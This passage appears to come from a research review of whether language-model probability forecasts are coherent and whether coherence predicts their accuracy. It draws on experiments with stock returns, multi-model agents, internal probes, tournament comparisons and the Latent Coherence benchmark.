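Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. People's answers show the same pattern, which is what we would expect from counting a small sample. In the Bayesian sampler with eight cases and β = 1, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points for an event with an underlying probability of 50%, 8.5 points at 90% and zero at 100%.

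Zhu and Griffiths think the Bayesian sampler describes language models better, because under certain assumptions predicting the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference. They admit that the models' answers fit both theories and that one assumption, that the order of the data doesn't matter, may not hold for individual words. The sums also can't show that the underlying probabilities are coherent because, as Zhu and Griffiths note, someone who gave the same answer to every question would produce a similar pattern. If the answer were always 50%, the sums would be 0, 0.5 and 1. However, the models' answers varied, unlike those of such a person.

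### The same questions in different prompts

Andrews and Sarkar ran the most thorough experiments on elicitation. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. All the dates fall after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, their main model, so it could not have learned the results in training. They gave the model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, but not the company's name. In the baseline version, they asked each of the fourteen questions about the next day's return in a new session, as if it came from a different user.

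They then changed one thing at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All fourteen questions in one prompt | Almost none left |
| An event and its complement in one prompt | Lower |
| Two events in one prompt, neither containing the other | Higher |
| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
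| Telling the model to count them itself, then use judgement | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Adding an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks |

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so there was hardly any noise to remove. A model that drew a few new samples for each answer would be unlikely to repeat itself this often. The result also agrees with Fluri and colleagues' earlier finding that random variation explained only a small part of the contradictions in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

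Some of the contradictions may be counting mistakes. In the example used earlier to explain the linear program, the model was given 60 past returns, and its answers of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, the model seems to have counted the returns separately for each question and got one of the counts wrong. This would explain why supplying the counts reduced incoherence. It may also explain why instructions to count increased it, since the model then had to count and adjust separately in every session. Andrews and Sarkar don't test this explanation, and one example is weak evidence for it.

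The person requesting the forecast added the irrelevant remarks in a note. They wrote "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", or mentioned that they had had coffee, were scared about the stock, or had savings invested in it. At least six of the seven remarks significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases came when the person expressed optimism, and when they claimed to know little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%.

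One possible reason is that the model moves every answer slightly towards the number in the remark. Suppose it would have given an event 40% and its complement 60%, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. The total would stay at 100% only if the pull were towards 50%. A model that did this would look optimistic on OptimismBench, regardless of how it judged the outcomes. The remarks without numbers need another explanation, such as a change in tone that affects some questions more than others.

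When Andrews and Sarkar showed the model the returns of two stocks instead of one, its answers about a single stock became less coherent, even though the added information was relevant. Small changes in wording also had effects that were hard to predict. The model's next-day forecasts were more coherent when they asked it to think about the next three days than about the next two.

The result for the full list of fourteen questions is the strongest evidence that the model can be coherent, but at least two explanations fit it. The model may have a single distribution and report it accurately only when the full list shows how the questions are related. Or it may have no fixed distribution and simply choose four numbers that add up to 1, then calculate the other ten answers from them. Other evidence suggests that correct sums don't guarantee deeper coherence. In *Latent Coherence*, every model's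 probabilities for a set of alternatives typically added up to within two points of 100%, yet the models still broke the rule of total probability.

We don't know whether these changes made the forecasts more or less accurate, because Andrews and Sarkar report Brier scores only for their comparison of fifteen models. The contradictions alone would have little effect on accuracy. A tenfold increase raises the incoherence score from about 0.002 to about 0.02. At 0.02, there is a coherent set of answers within two percentage points of every answer the model gave, so the guaranteed gain in Brier score from removing the contradictions is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. A remark that gave the forecasts a coherent bias could reduce accuracy much more.

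### Contradictions between coherent components

Some contradictions appear only when an AI agent divides a problem among several components, each a separate call to a model, and combines their answers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four components each estimate the chance that a different sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or anything else) will produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. Exactly one sector must be right, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 250%. A pull towards 50% can't explain a total this high, since four answers of 50% add up to only 200%.

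An agent's probabilities can contradict each other even if each of its components is coherent. Suppose Claude gives an event 60% and its complement 40%, while Llama gives them 75% and 25%. If an agent takes the event's probability from Claude and the complement's from Llama, the total is 85%. It falls 15 points short of 100% because the two models' estimates differ by 15 points. Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no logical relation links one component's questions to another's.

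To see how often this happens, Kotawala used 469 groups of related questions, most of them from Paleka and colleagues and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3-70B answered every question. Kotawala moved each model's answers to the nearest coherent set, so that no model contradicted itself, and then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. Doing this four times for each group gave 1,876 combined sets of answers.

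| Type of group | Share with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| Complement pair | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

With four models to choose from, both halves of a complement pair come from the same model about a quarter of the time, and then they can't contradict each other. At most about 75% of pairs can therefore be contradictory, and 66% is not far from that. For three of the four types, a formula based only on how much the models disagreed also predicted the size of the contradictions, measured as the average squared distance from coherence, to within 7%.

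When four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, between 22% and 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the type of question. If Kotawala first made each run coherent, as in the main experiment, the runs could contradict one another only where their answers differed, which suggests noise. Kotawala rules out sampling noise as the source because contradictions persisted at a temperature of zero and grew for two of the four question types. This is good evidence that noise isn't the only cause, but noise could still contribute to the contradictions between repeated runs.

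Stronger models contradicted one another slightly more often, but by less. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 97.8% of the combined answers to the Polymarket groups were incoherent, up from 94% with the weaker models. The average distance from the nearest coherent set fell from 0.118 to 0.072. (This is straight-line distance over all the answers in a group, so it isn't comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's score.)

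Telling the components how their questions are related helps, but much less than it did for GPT-OSS-120B. In 20 groups, Kotawala first showed each component only its own outcome. The component then answered again after seeing the full list of outcomes, a reminder that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other components' answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. The distance fell in 16 groups and rose in three, and no group became fully coherent. Each component controls only one probability, so it can't adjust them all together as a model answering every question in one reply can. Giving components search results didn't help. The average distance rose from 0.260 to 0.283 in a test on 30 groups, much as headlines had made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

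### Do stated probabilities reflect beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. On one influential view, a system has a belief if assuming it has that belief lets us predict its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this view into a test without judging whether it is correct. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They gave a model 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability or rating and others asking for a decision or offering a bet.

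They then summed up each model's view of a case in a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

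A model can state incoherent probabilities even if it has a single degree of belief in each event. The formula s = 0.8p + 0.1, which produced the table of distorted answers above, keeps events in the same order, and an observer who knew it could recover every underlying probability exactly. Yet the stated numbers break the rule for "A or B" by ten points. Smolin and Wilder find something similar in weaker models, whose answers to differently framed questions can sometimes reflect the same belief on mismatched scales. Such a model might give an event a 60% chance but turn down a bet on it at two to one.

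Each case in Smolin and Wilder's test concerns only one event, so the test wouldn't reveal a conflict between a model's steady beliefs about A and about "A or B". They also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons. Two conversations with the same model may therefore end with sets of beliefs that are each coherent but contradict each other, as Kotawala's components do.

A model's stated probabilities may also leave out information that it uses in its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treating only some of them. If the patients it recommends treating turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions must have used information that the 30%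 left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in medical diagnosis tasks, but only small ones in the strongest models. Unlike a coherence check, this test requires knowing which patients had the disease.

Researchers with access to the numbers a model computes as it processes text can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read information from them. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out to be right. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was overconfident. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75% confidence. Its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the probe.

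There is only weak evidence that this model had a better estimate internally than the one it gave. The probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, since each rated the right forecast in a pair higher about 76% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, but it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known results, which could have taught it how much to discount the model's confidence. Yamin and colleagues raise this problem with probes in general, because training labels add outside information and the output may therefore not be the model's own belief. In a test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated one model's stated confidence, and its calibration error was then slightly lower than the probe's (12.5 points against 14.3). GLM-4.5-Air is a better candidate for hidden knowledge, since its probe rated the right forecast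 higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for its stated confidence.

The same researchers tested how much reasoning affects a forecast by making the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it would usually have reached by reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs change during reasoning, though the models and tasks differed. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what influenced a forecast. In 460 cases, removing one news article from the prompt moved the 8B model's forecast by more than five points, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation. So if two forecasts contradict each other, the model's explanations may not show why.

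Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to test the coherence of twelve open models. The probes estimated the probability that a model treats a given factual statement as true, false or neither. The statements were about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings.

They mainly study stability, which they measure by putting another statement before a claim, as in "Given x, P". They use only statements that the model doesn't reject, and count how often the claim keeps enough support to qualify as a belief. In a typical model, the average claim about a city still qualified after 88% of these additions, compared with 74% for word meanings and 71% for medicines. Most of the added statements are about other cities, words or medicines, so they ought to make little difference. Irrelevant context therefore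 seems to affect internal estimates as well as stated ones. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, less stable beliefs also tended to shift more when a user challenged them, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11.

Dies and colleagues compared models' internal probability estimates for P, for x and for "Given x, P", and found that no more than 0.21% of the combinations satisfied all the coherence rules in any model and topic. The violations were mostly small, and correcting them typically meant adjusting each probability by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. The rules differ from those of ordinary probability, in which evidence for P can make P more probable. Here, "Given x, P" counts as true only if P is true, so it can never be more probable than P alone.

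These results could mean that the models' beliefs are slightly incoherent, or that the probes misread coherent beliefs. The choice of probe matters, since one of the three types tested produced larger violations than the others. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of how much support a model gives a statement, and caution against treating them as direct observations of its beliefs. An error of a few points in the probe's estimates would produce contradictions of this size even if the model's beliefs were perfectly coherent.

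## Do more coherent forecasters make more accurate forecasts?

More coherent models usually make more accurate forecasts, at least in comparisons between different models. In three studies, models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. But the link depends heavily on which coherence rule researchers check. Coherence on complement pairs predicted accuracy on one set of questions but not on another. Some of the link probably exists because more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate. All three studies used questions that resolved within months.

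### Fifteen forecasters, two sets of questions

Paleka and colleagues compared the incoherence of 15 forecasters with their accuracy. They built the forecasters from eight 2024 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most models were used for at least two forecasters, for example one that gave only a number and one that reasoned first.

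To measure accuracy, the researchers used the 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which resolved between May and mid-August 2024. They also used 1,000 of the questions that GPT-4o had written from news articles, which resolved in July and August. All the events came after the models' training cutoffs. A model with internet access checked or supplied the answers to the news questions, and it was wrong less than 5% of the time.

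They then calculated the correlation between incoherence and Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. If the correlation is zero, the more coherent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also more accurate half the time. For data that follow a bell curve, this rises to two thirds at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 86% at 0.9.

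The table gives the correlations for arbitrage profit. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answered 50% to everything would pass the check.

| Check | Website questions | News questions | Does 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
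| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Paleka and colleagues say that their consistency metrics correlate positively with accuracy on both sets of questions. This is true of the combined scores, but three of the ten checks correlate negatively with accuracy on the news questions. The most negative correlation is for Negation, the check that uses complement pairs. Forecasters whose paired answers summed to nearly 100% tended, if anything, to be less accurate on those questions.

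The frequentist measure gives higher combined correlations, 0.85 on the website questions and 0.66 on the news questions. It also greatly changes the correlations for some individual checks, such as ExpEvidence, which rises from 0.20 to 0.77 on the website questions.

### Why do conditional checks do best?

One likely reason is that conditional checks detect overcautious forecasters. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the three that a forecaster would fail by answering 50% to everything.

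Suppose event A has a 20% chance, and B has a 50% chance if A happens, so the chance of both is 10%. A model that moves every probability halfway to 50% would answer 35%, 50% and 30%. These answers would pass the Negation check but fail the Cond check, which requires the probability of both events to be 35% × 50%, or 17.5%. The same shift toward 50% also makes the forecasts less accurate. The answer for both events is 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to its expected squared error.

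Cautious forecasts might also explain the negative correlation for Negation. If a model stays near 50%, its probabilities for a question and its negation must sum to nearly 100%, as coherence requires. A more confident and more accurate model often gives answers near 0% or 100%, where the arbitrage measure penalizes a gap of the same size more heavily.

The same forecasters can rank in opposite orders on different checks. On news questions, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more Negation checks than GPT-4o-mini (52% against 43%) but far fewer CondCond checks (54% against 85%).

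Caution can't explain every result in the table. The But check has a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20 on the website questions, while the And check predicts accuracy well on both sets, even though a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes it. Conditional questions are also harder, because the model has to suppose that something has happened and work out what would follow, so they may predict accuracy well because they are a good test of general ability.

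The 0.92 for Cond is probably also inflated by luck, because it is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions). Still, all eight correlations for Cond and CondCond are at least 0.69, which would be unlikely by luck alone. The eight come from the same forecasters, though, so they aren't independent.

### Are abler models simply better at both?

The sample of 15 forecasters is small, and Paleka and colleagues dropped any whose Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. If 14 remained, the 95% confidence interval for the combined correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.87 on website questions and from −0.06 to 0.81, which includes zero, on news questions. These intervals are too narrow because several forecasters use the same model.

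The researchers excluded the least accurate forecasters because a single forecaster that is both very inaccurate and incoherent can produce a high correlation between coherence and accuracy by itself. This was a sensible precaution, but the rule would also exclude a forecaster that was coherent and very inaccurate, which is the most important kind of counterexample. The only excluded forecaster they name is the smallest Llama model answering without reasoning, so the rule may have made little difference here.

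General ability is a more serious problem. A model that reasons well and knows a lot will probably forecast better and contradict itself less, even if neither causes the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the correlation. For comparison, they looked at error rates on the college-level questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Predictor of Brier score | Website questions | News questions |
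|---|---|---|
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| All ten checks, arbitrage profit | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Cond check, arbitrage profit | 0.92 | 0.71 |

When incoherence was measured by arbitrage profit, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU, an exam that involves no forecasting. With so few forecasters, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Cond check alone predicted accuracy much better than MMLU did, but it stood out only once the results for all ten checks were known. The comparison may also slightly understate how well MMLU predicts accuracy, because the researchers could match its scores to their forecasters only approximately.

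MMLU scores can't explain the whole link between coherence and accuracy, since they predict accuracy less well than incoherence does. How much they explain depends on the correlation between incoherence and MMLU error. If it were 0.5, adjusting for MMLU would lower the website correlation from 0.62 to about 0.48, and if it were 0.8, to about 0.36. With 14 forecasters, neither figure would be distinguishable from zero. MMLU is also an imperfect measure of ability, and a better one might explain more.

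Someone choosing between two unfamiliar models can use a coherence score even if it only reflects general ability. Such a score would be less useful to someone who already knows how able the models are, or who wants to know whether a new prompt has improved a forecaster, because they need coherence to predict accuracy among forecasters of equal ability. Paleka and colleagues released their data, so anyone could start by comparing the same model with and without reasoning to see whether the more coherent version is also more accurate.

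### Stock forecasts by newer models

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link among fifteen newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model answered the fourteen questions about the next day's return for each of 100 stock-days. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.76 to 0.97).

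The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar compared all 105 pairs of the fifteen models and found a statistically clear difference in incoherence for 101 pairs, but in Brier score for only 32. A coherence test can therefore separate models with much less data, but this is useful only if it ranks them by the quality we want to measure.

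The narrow range of Brier scores also suggests that this task requires little forecasting skill. Next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable. If three quarters of them fall within one standard deviation of zero, split evenly between rises and falls, a forecaster who gave these frequencies for every stock would expect a Brier score of about 0.196, compared with 0.214 for giving each of the four ranges 25%. The fifteen models' scores cover almost exactly the range between these two scores.

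So the accuracy ranking may mostly reflect which models can turn a list of past returns into sensible frequencies. A model that miscounts the returns will give probabilities that are less accurate and that contradict each other. This would produce a strong correlation between coherence and accuracy on stock questions, but that correlation would be little evidence about forecasts of elections or wars, which are difficult for other reasons. Andrews and Sarkar say that their results don't show what would happen in other domains.

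For the worst models, incoherence also reduces accuracy directly. Mistral Small 3.2's answers were typically about 20 points from coherence, so some coherent set of answers would have had a total squared error lower by at least 0.2², or 0.04, whatever the stock did. Averaged over fourteen answers, that would lower the Brier score by about 0.003, roughly 15% of the gap between the best and worst of the fifteen models. The actual loss of accuracy could be several times larger. For the most coherent models, the guaranteed loss is negligible, so it can't explain their ranking.

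Memorization could also explain the correlation. Several models have knowledge cutoffs later than the dates in the test, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. But the researchers withheld the companies' names, and the best Brier score is about what a forecaster would get by using past frequencies alone. A model that had memorized many outcomes should have scored far better.

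General ability doesn't explain these results well either. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was more coherent than every other model, including newer flagship models such as Claude Opus 5. The amount of reasoning might explain this. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, and a model that reasons at length by default may count the returns more carefully.

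### Contradictions of common sense

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses questions closer to those people actually ask forecasters. Nine AI agents answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions about recent events. Each agent spent several minutes on a question, reading pages from a copy of the web frozen before the outcome. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

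FutureSearch measures something broader than coherence, because its agents rarely fail simple logical checks. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These answers break no rule of probability, since Austria is one of those countries. But they imply that if Russia invades any of them, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria, which is absurd. A model reviews each agent's forecasts for problems like this and revises them. The agent's consistency score is the average size of these revisions, in percentage points.

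The review moved the forecasts of the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, the least of the nine (0.96 points per question) and those of the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, the most (2.04 points). These two agents account for much of the agreement between the rankings. The next four agents by accuracy had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another, too close to tell apart even with 1,430 questions. With only nine agents, some of them variants of the same model, the correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.97.

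The bigger difficulty is that the reviewing model has to rely on knowledge of the world, because the rules of probability alone can't show that Austria is an unlikely target. The score therefore partly measures how far an agent's forecasts are from another capable model's judgment of what is reasonable, and agreement with a capable forecaster would predict accuracy even if coherence didn't matter. The score may still be a good way to rank agents before the outcomes are known, but it is weaker evidence about whether contradictions themselves predict inaccuracy.

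A single mistaken assumption can shift many forecasts together. A model that overestimates how easy ceasefires are to reach will also overestimate the chances of talks, a truce and a troop withdrawal, and these forecasts will be consistent with each other. FutureSearch therefore seems too optimistic in arguing that a set of forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if it coherently describes a different world, and that this takes effort when every forecast has to look reasonable.

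### People who understand probability forecast better

Early studies of people found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, and the economists who answered questions about prostate cancer showed none either. More recent work on forecasting has found one. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people can apply rules such as the one for complement pairs, or the rule that an event is at least as likely to happen within two years as within one. In three forecasting tournaments with incentives for accuracy, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. The scale also predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

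In an earlier study, Ho and Budescu (2020) gave the scale to 243 people who forecast on the website Good Judgment Open. The correlation between coherence and Brier score was −0.41, so more coherent people tended to have lower, and therefore better, Brier scores. If we picked two of these people at random, the one with the higher coherence score would be the better forecaster about 63% of the time. Numeracy and cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it) predicted accuracy less well.

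The link also appears when researchers select people for accuracy and then test their coherence. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did as well as or better than other forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherence.

These findings support a link between coherence and accuracy, but general ability complicates their interpretation too. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted forecasting accuracy. The Coherence Forecasting Scale tests people's knowledge of probability with questions that have right answers, whereas the tests on models look for contradictions in forecasts about real events. Still, the scale's advantage over numeracy and cognitive reflection suggests that it measures something more specific than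 general ability.

Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, looked for contradictions in people's actual judgements. More coherent people were again more accurate, so giving their judgements more weight improved the group's average. But the benefit was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to measure coherence. If the same is true of models, a coherence score from one topic will be less useful for predicting accuracy on another.

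### Consistent and wrong

The main contrary result comes from *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. The researchers asked eight models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each in four different wordings. The models answered in words instead of probabilities. Other models judged whether the answers to different wordings meant the same thing, and the researchers measured accuracy against reference answers.

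Across the eight models, the published scores for consistency and accuracy are negatively correlated, at about −0.77 on one of the two accuracy measures and −0.47 on the other. OPT-350M, a tiny model, scored 2.1 for consistency and 49.0 for accuracy, while the far larger text-davinci-003 scored 53.9 and 43.9.

OPT-350M's answers probably weren't really more accurate. Both accuracy measures reward an answer for resembling the reference text, and they agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.41 for text-davinci-003). For that model, one of the accuracy measures had a correlation of 0.44 with a measure of consistency, so the claim that accuracy and consistency are independent also seems too strong. All eight models are also long out of date.

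The choice of benchmark still matters for more recent tests. If a model has learned the myth that people use only 10–20% of their brains, it will probably repeat it however the question is worded. Larger models have often done worse on TruthfulQA, and Raj and colleagues found that larger models were also more consistent. When most errors are misconceptions that a model repeats across wordings, a consistent answer is no more likely to be true. Rewording also seems to be a weak test for forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the Paraphrase check and accuracy on the news questions.

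### Questions nobody can score yet

A coherence score would be most valuable for comparing forecasters on questions about the distant future. This assumes that the link between coherence and accuracy found on short-range questions also holds for questions that take years to resolve.

Andrews and Sarkar's test of one model's forecasts of daily stock returns two, five and ten years ahead shows that incoherence can be measured at any range. The results don't show that incoherence predicts accuracy at these ranges, because the test covered only one model and the returns aren't known yet. The scores at the three ranges also had overlapping confidence intervals, so they don't indicate whether forecasting ten years ahead is harder for the model than forecasting two.

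A model could easily make a serious error in these forecasts without giving contradictory answers. The questions define a large move by the stock's volatility over the previous 60 days. Suppose that volatility doubles over the next ten years. If returns follow a bell curve, the share within one old standard deviation would drop from 68% to 38%. A model that predicted no change in volatility could answer 68% and give consistent answers to the other questions. Its incoherence score would be zero, even though its answer was wrong by 30 percentage points.

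The benchmark for 2028 covers a much wider range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues built its 3,000 checks, 300 for each of the ten rules, from 900 questions. One question asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. They ran only one forecaster, GPT-4o with reasoning, as a baseline. The model failed 66% of Cond checks but only 7% of Consequence checks, and its average arbitrage profit across all ten rules was 0.029. They call the consistency scores on this benchmark the "best proxy available" for comparing long-term forecasting ability, but add that "many caveats apply".

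Coherence may well be the best available proxy for accuracy, but the correlations from 2024 are a weak basis for relying on it. Over a few months, a forecaster can misread the news or be too cautious, and conditional checks can catch some of these errors. Over several years, more may depend on broad assumptions, such as whether a country's growth will continue. A model that overestimates Australia's growth will probably also overestimate its employment and tax revenue, without becoming incoherent. If such errors make up a larger share of all errors on long-range questions, coherence will predict accuracy less well there.

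Before 2028, researchers could test whether the correlation between incoherence and Brier score is weaker for questions that take six months to resolve than for those that resolve within a week. The 2028 questions will allow a more direct test if researchers collect forecasts from many models before the outcomes are known, since GPT-4o's answers alone won't provide a ranking of models to check.

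## Within one model, are the incoherent answers the inaccurate ones?

Incoherent answers are often the inaccurate ones, but not reliably. In the most direct test, all seven models tended to be less accurate where they contradicted themselves more. A large contradiction is therefore a good reason to double-check an answer, but finding only a small one is much weaker evidence that the answer is accurate. A contradiction also doesn't show which of the conflicting answers to keep.

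Someone who already uses a particular model needs to know which of its answers to distrust. They can't learn this from a ranking of models, even if more coherent models are more accurate. Suppose the probabilities one model gives to an event and its complement always add up to two points away from 100%, another model's are always ten points away, and the model with the smaller gap is more accurate. Coherence then ranks the two models correctly, but each model's gap is the same on every question, so the gap can't be used to find either model's worst answers.

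### Two routes to the same probability

Peter Potash built *Latent Coherence* from problems with exact answers so that he could measure contradictions and errors on the same questions. He was interested in a property that the nonprofit LawZero wants its proposed "Scientist AI" to have, which is giving the same probability whether it answers a question directly or averages over the possible explanations of the evidence.

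One problem is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, 30% of claims like this are true, careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. A source that got all five of its past reports right says the plant will close. A source with no track record says it won't, and so does the *Vigoum Gazette*, which got one of its three past reports right.

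The model has to infer from these records whether the *Gazette* is careful. In five separate conversations, it gives the chance that the plant will close, the chance that the *Gazette* is careful, the chance that it is careless, and the chance of closure if a completely reliable check showed the *Gazette* to be careful or, in the last conversation, careless. The exact answers fit together by the rule of total probability:

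0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

There is a 25.8% chance that the *Gazette* is careful, in which case its report lowers the plant's chance of closing to 11.4%. There is a 74.2% chance that it is careless, in which case its report is weak evidence and the plant's chance of closing is 37.4%. Overall, the plant has a 30.7% chance of closing.

Potash does the same calculation with the model's own answers about the parts. He then compares the result, D, with the model's direct answer, p:

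residual = log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( D / (1 − D) )

If a model got all the parts right but gave a direct answer of 40%, its residual would be −0.405 + 0.814, or about 0.41. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher. Residuals are in log-odds, so the difference between 1% and 2% counts as much as the difference between 33% and 50%. For answers close to 50%, every 0.1 of residual corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points.

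You can't tell from the residual which answer is wrong, or whether both are. Suppose a model gives equal probabilities to the *Gazette* being careful and being careless, but gets the other parts right. Its answers about the parts then imply a 24.4% chance of closure.

| Direct answer | Answer from the parts | Residual | Error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.7% | +0.41 | 0.41 |
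| 30.7% | 24.4% | +0.32 | 0 |
| 24.4% | 24.4% | 0 | 0.32 |

A model that made the same error about the *Gazette* by both routes would answer 24.4% both times, so its answers would be coherent but inaccurate.

Other problems involve a pump with one of three possible faults, or claims adapted from HoVer, a benchmark of statements that combine several facts. The HoVer problems use invented names so the models can't answer from memory. For example, the novelist Don DeLillo becomes "Corwin Ashby" and his publisher becomes "Ostrander & Pell". The claim is true only if all its parts are, so it must be false if Ostrander & Pell doesn't publish Ashby. There is a 48.7% chance that it does, in which case the claim has a 93.9% chance of being true, so the overall chance is about 46%.

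Many problems come in two versions. One gives every number the model needs, and the other uses only words, such as "almost always correct". The exact answer to the version with words is calculated from numbers that the model is not given.

### Contradictions that survive rewording

A residual can be a fluke, so Potash checked how many were by asking some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three residuals for a problem are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, they average zero and the contradictions look like noise. If they are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4, the model contradicts itself in the same direction each time.

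An average of three still contains some noise, with a third of the variance of a single residual. The calculation subtracts this:

(persistent residual)² = average of (three-wording mean)² − (noise)² / 3

A model that is noisy but coherent should score about zero. Here are the results for all seven models, in log-odds except where marked.

| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap in percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise |
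|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

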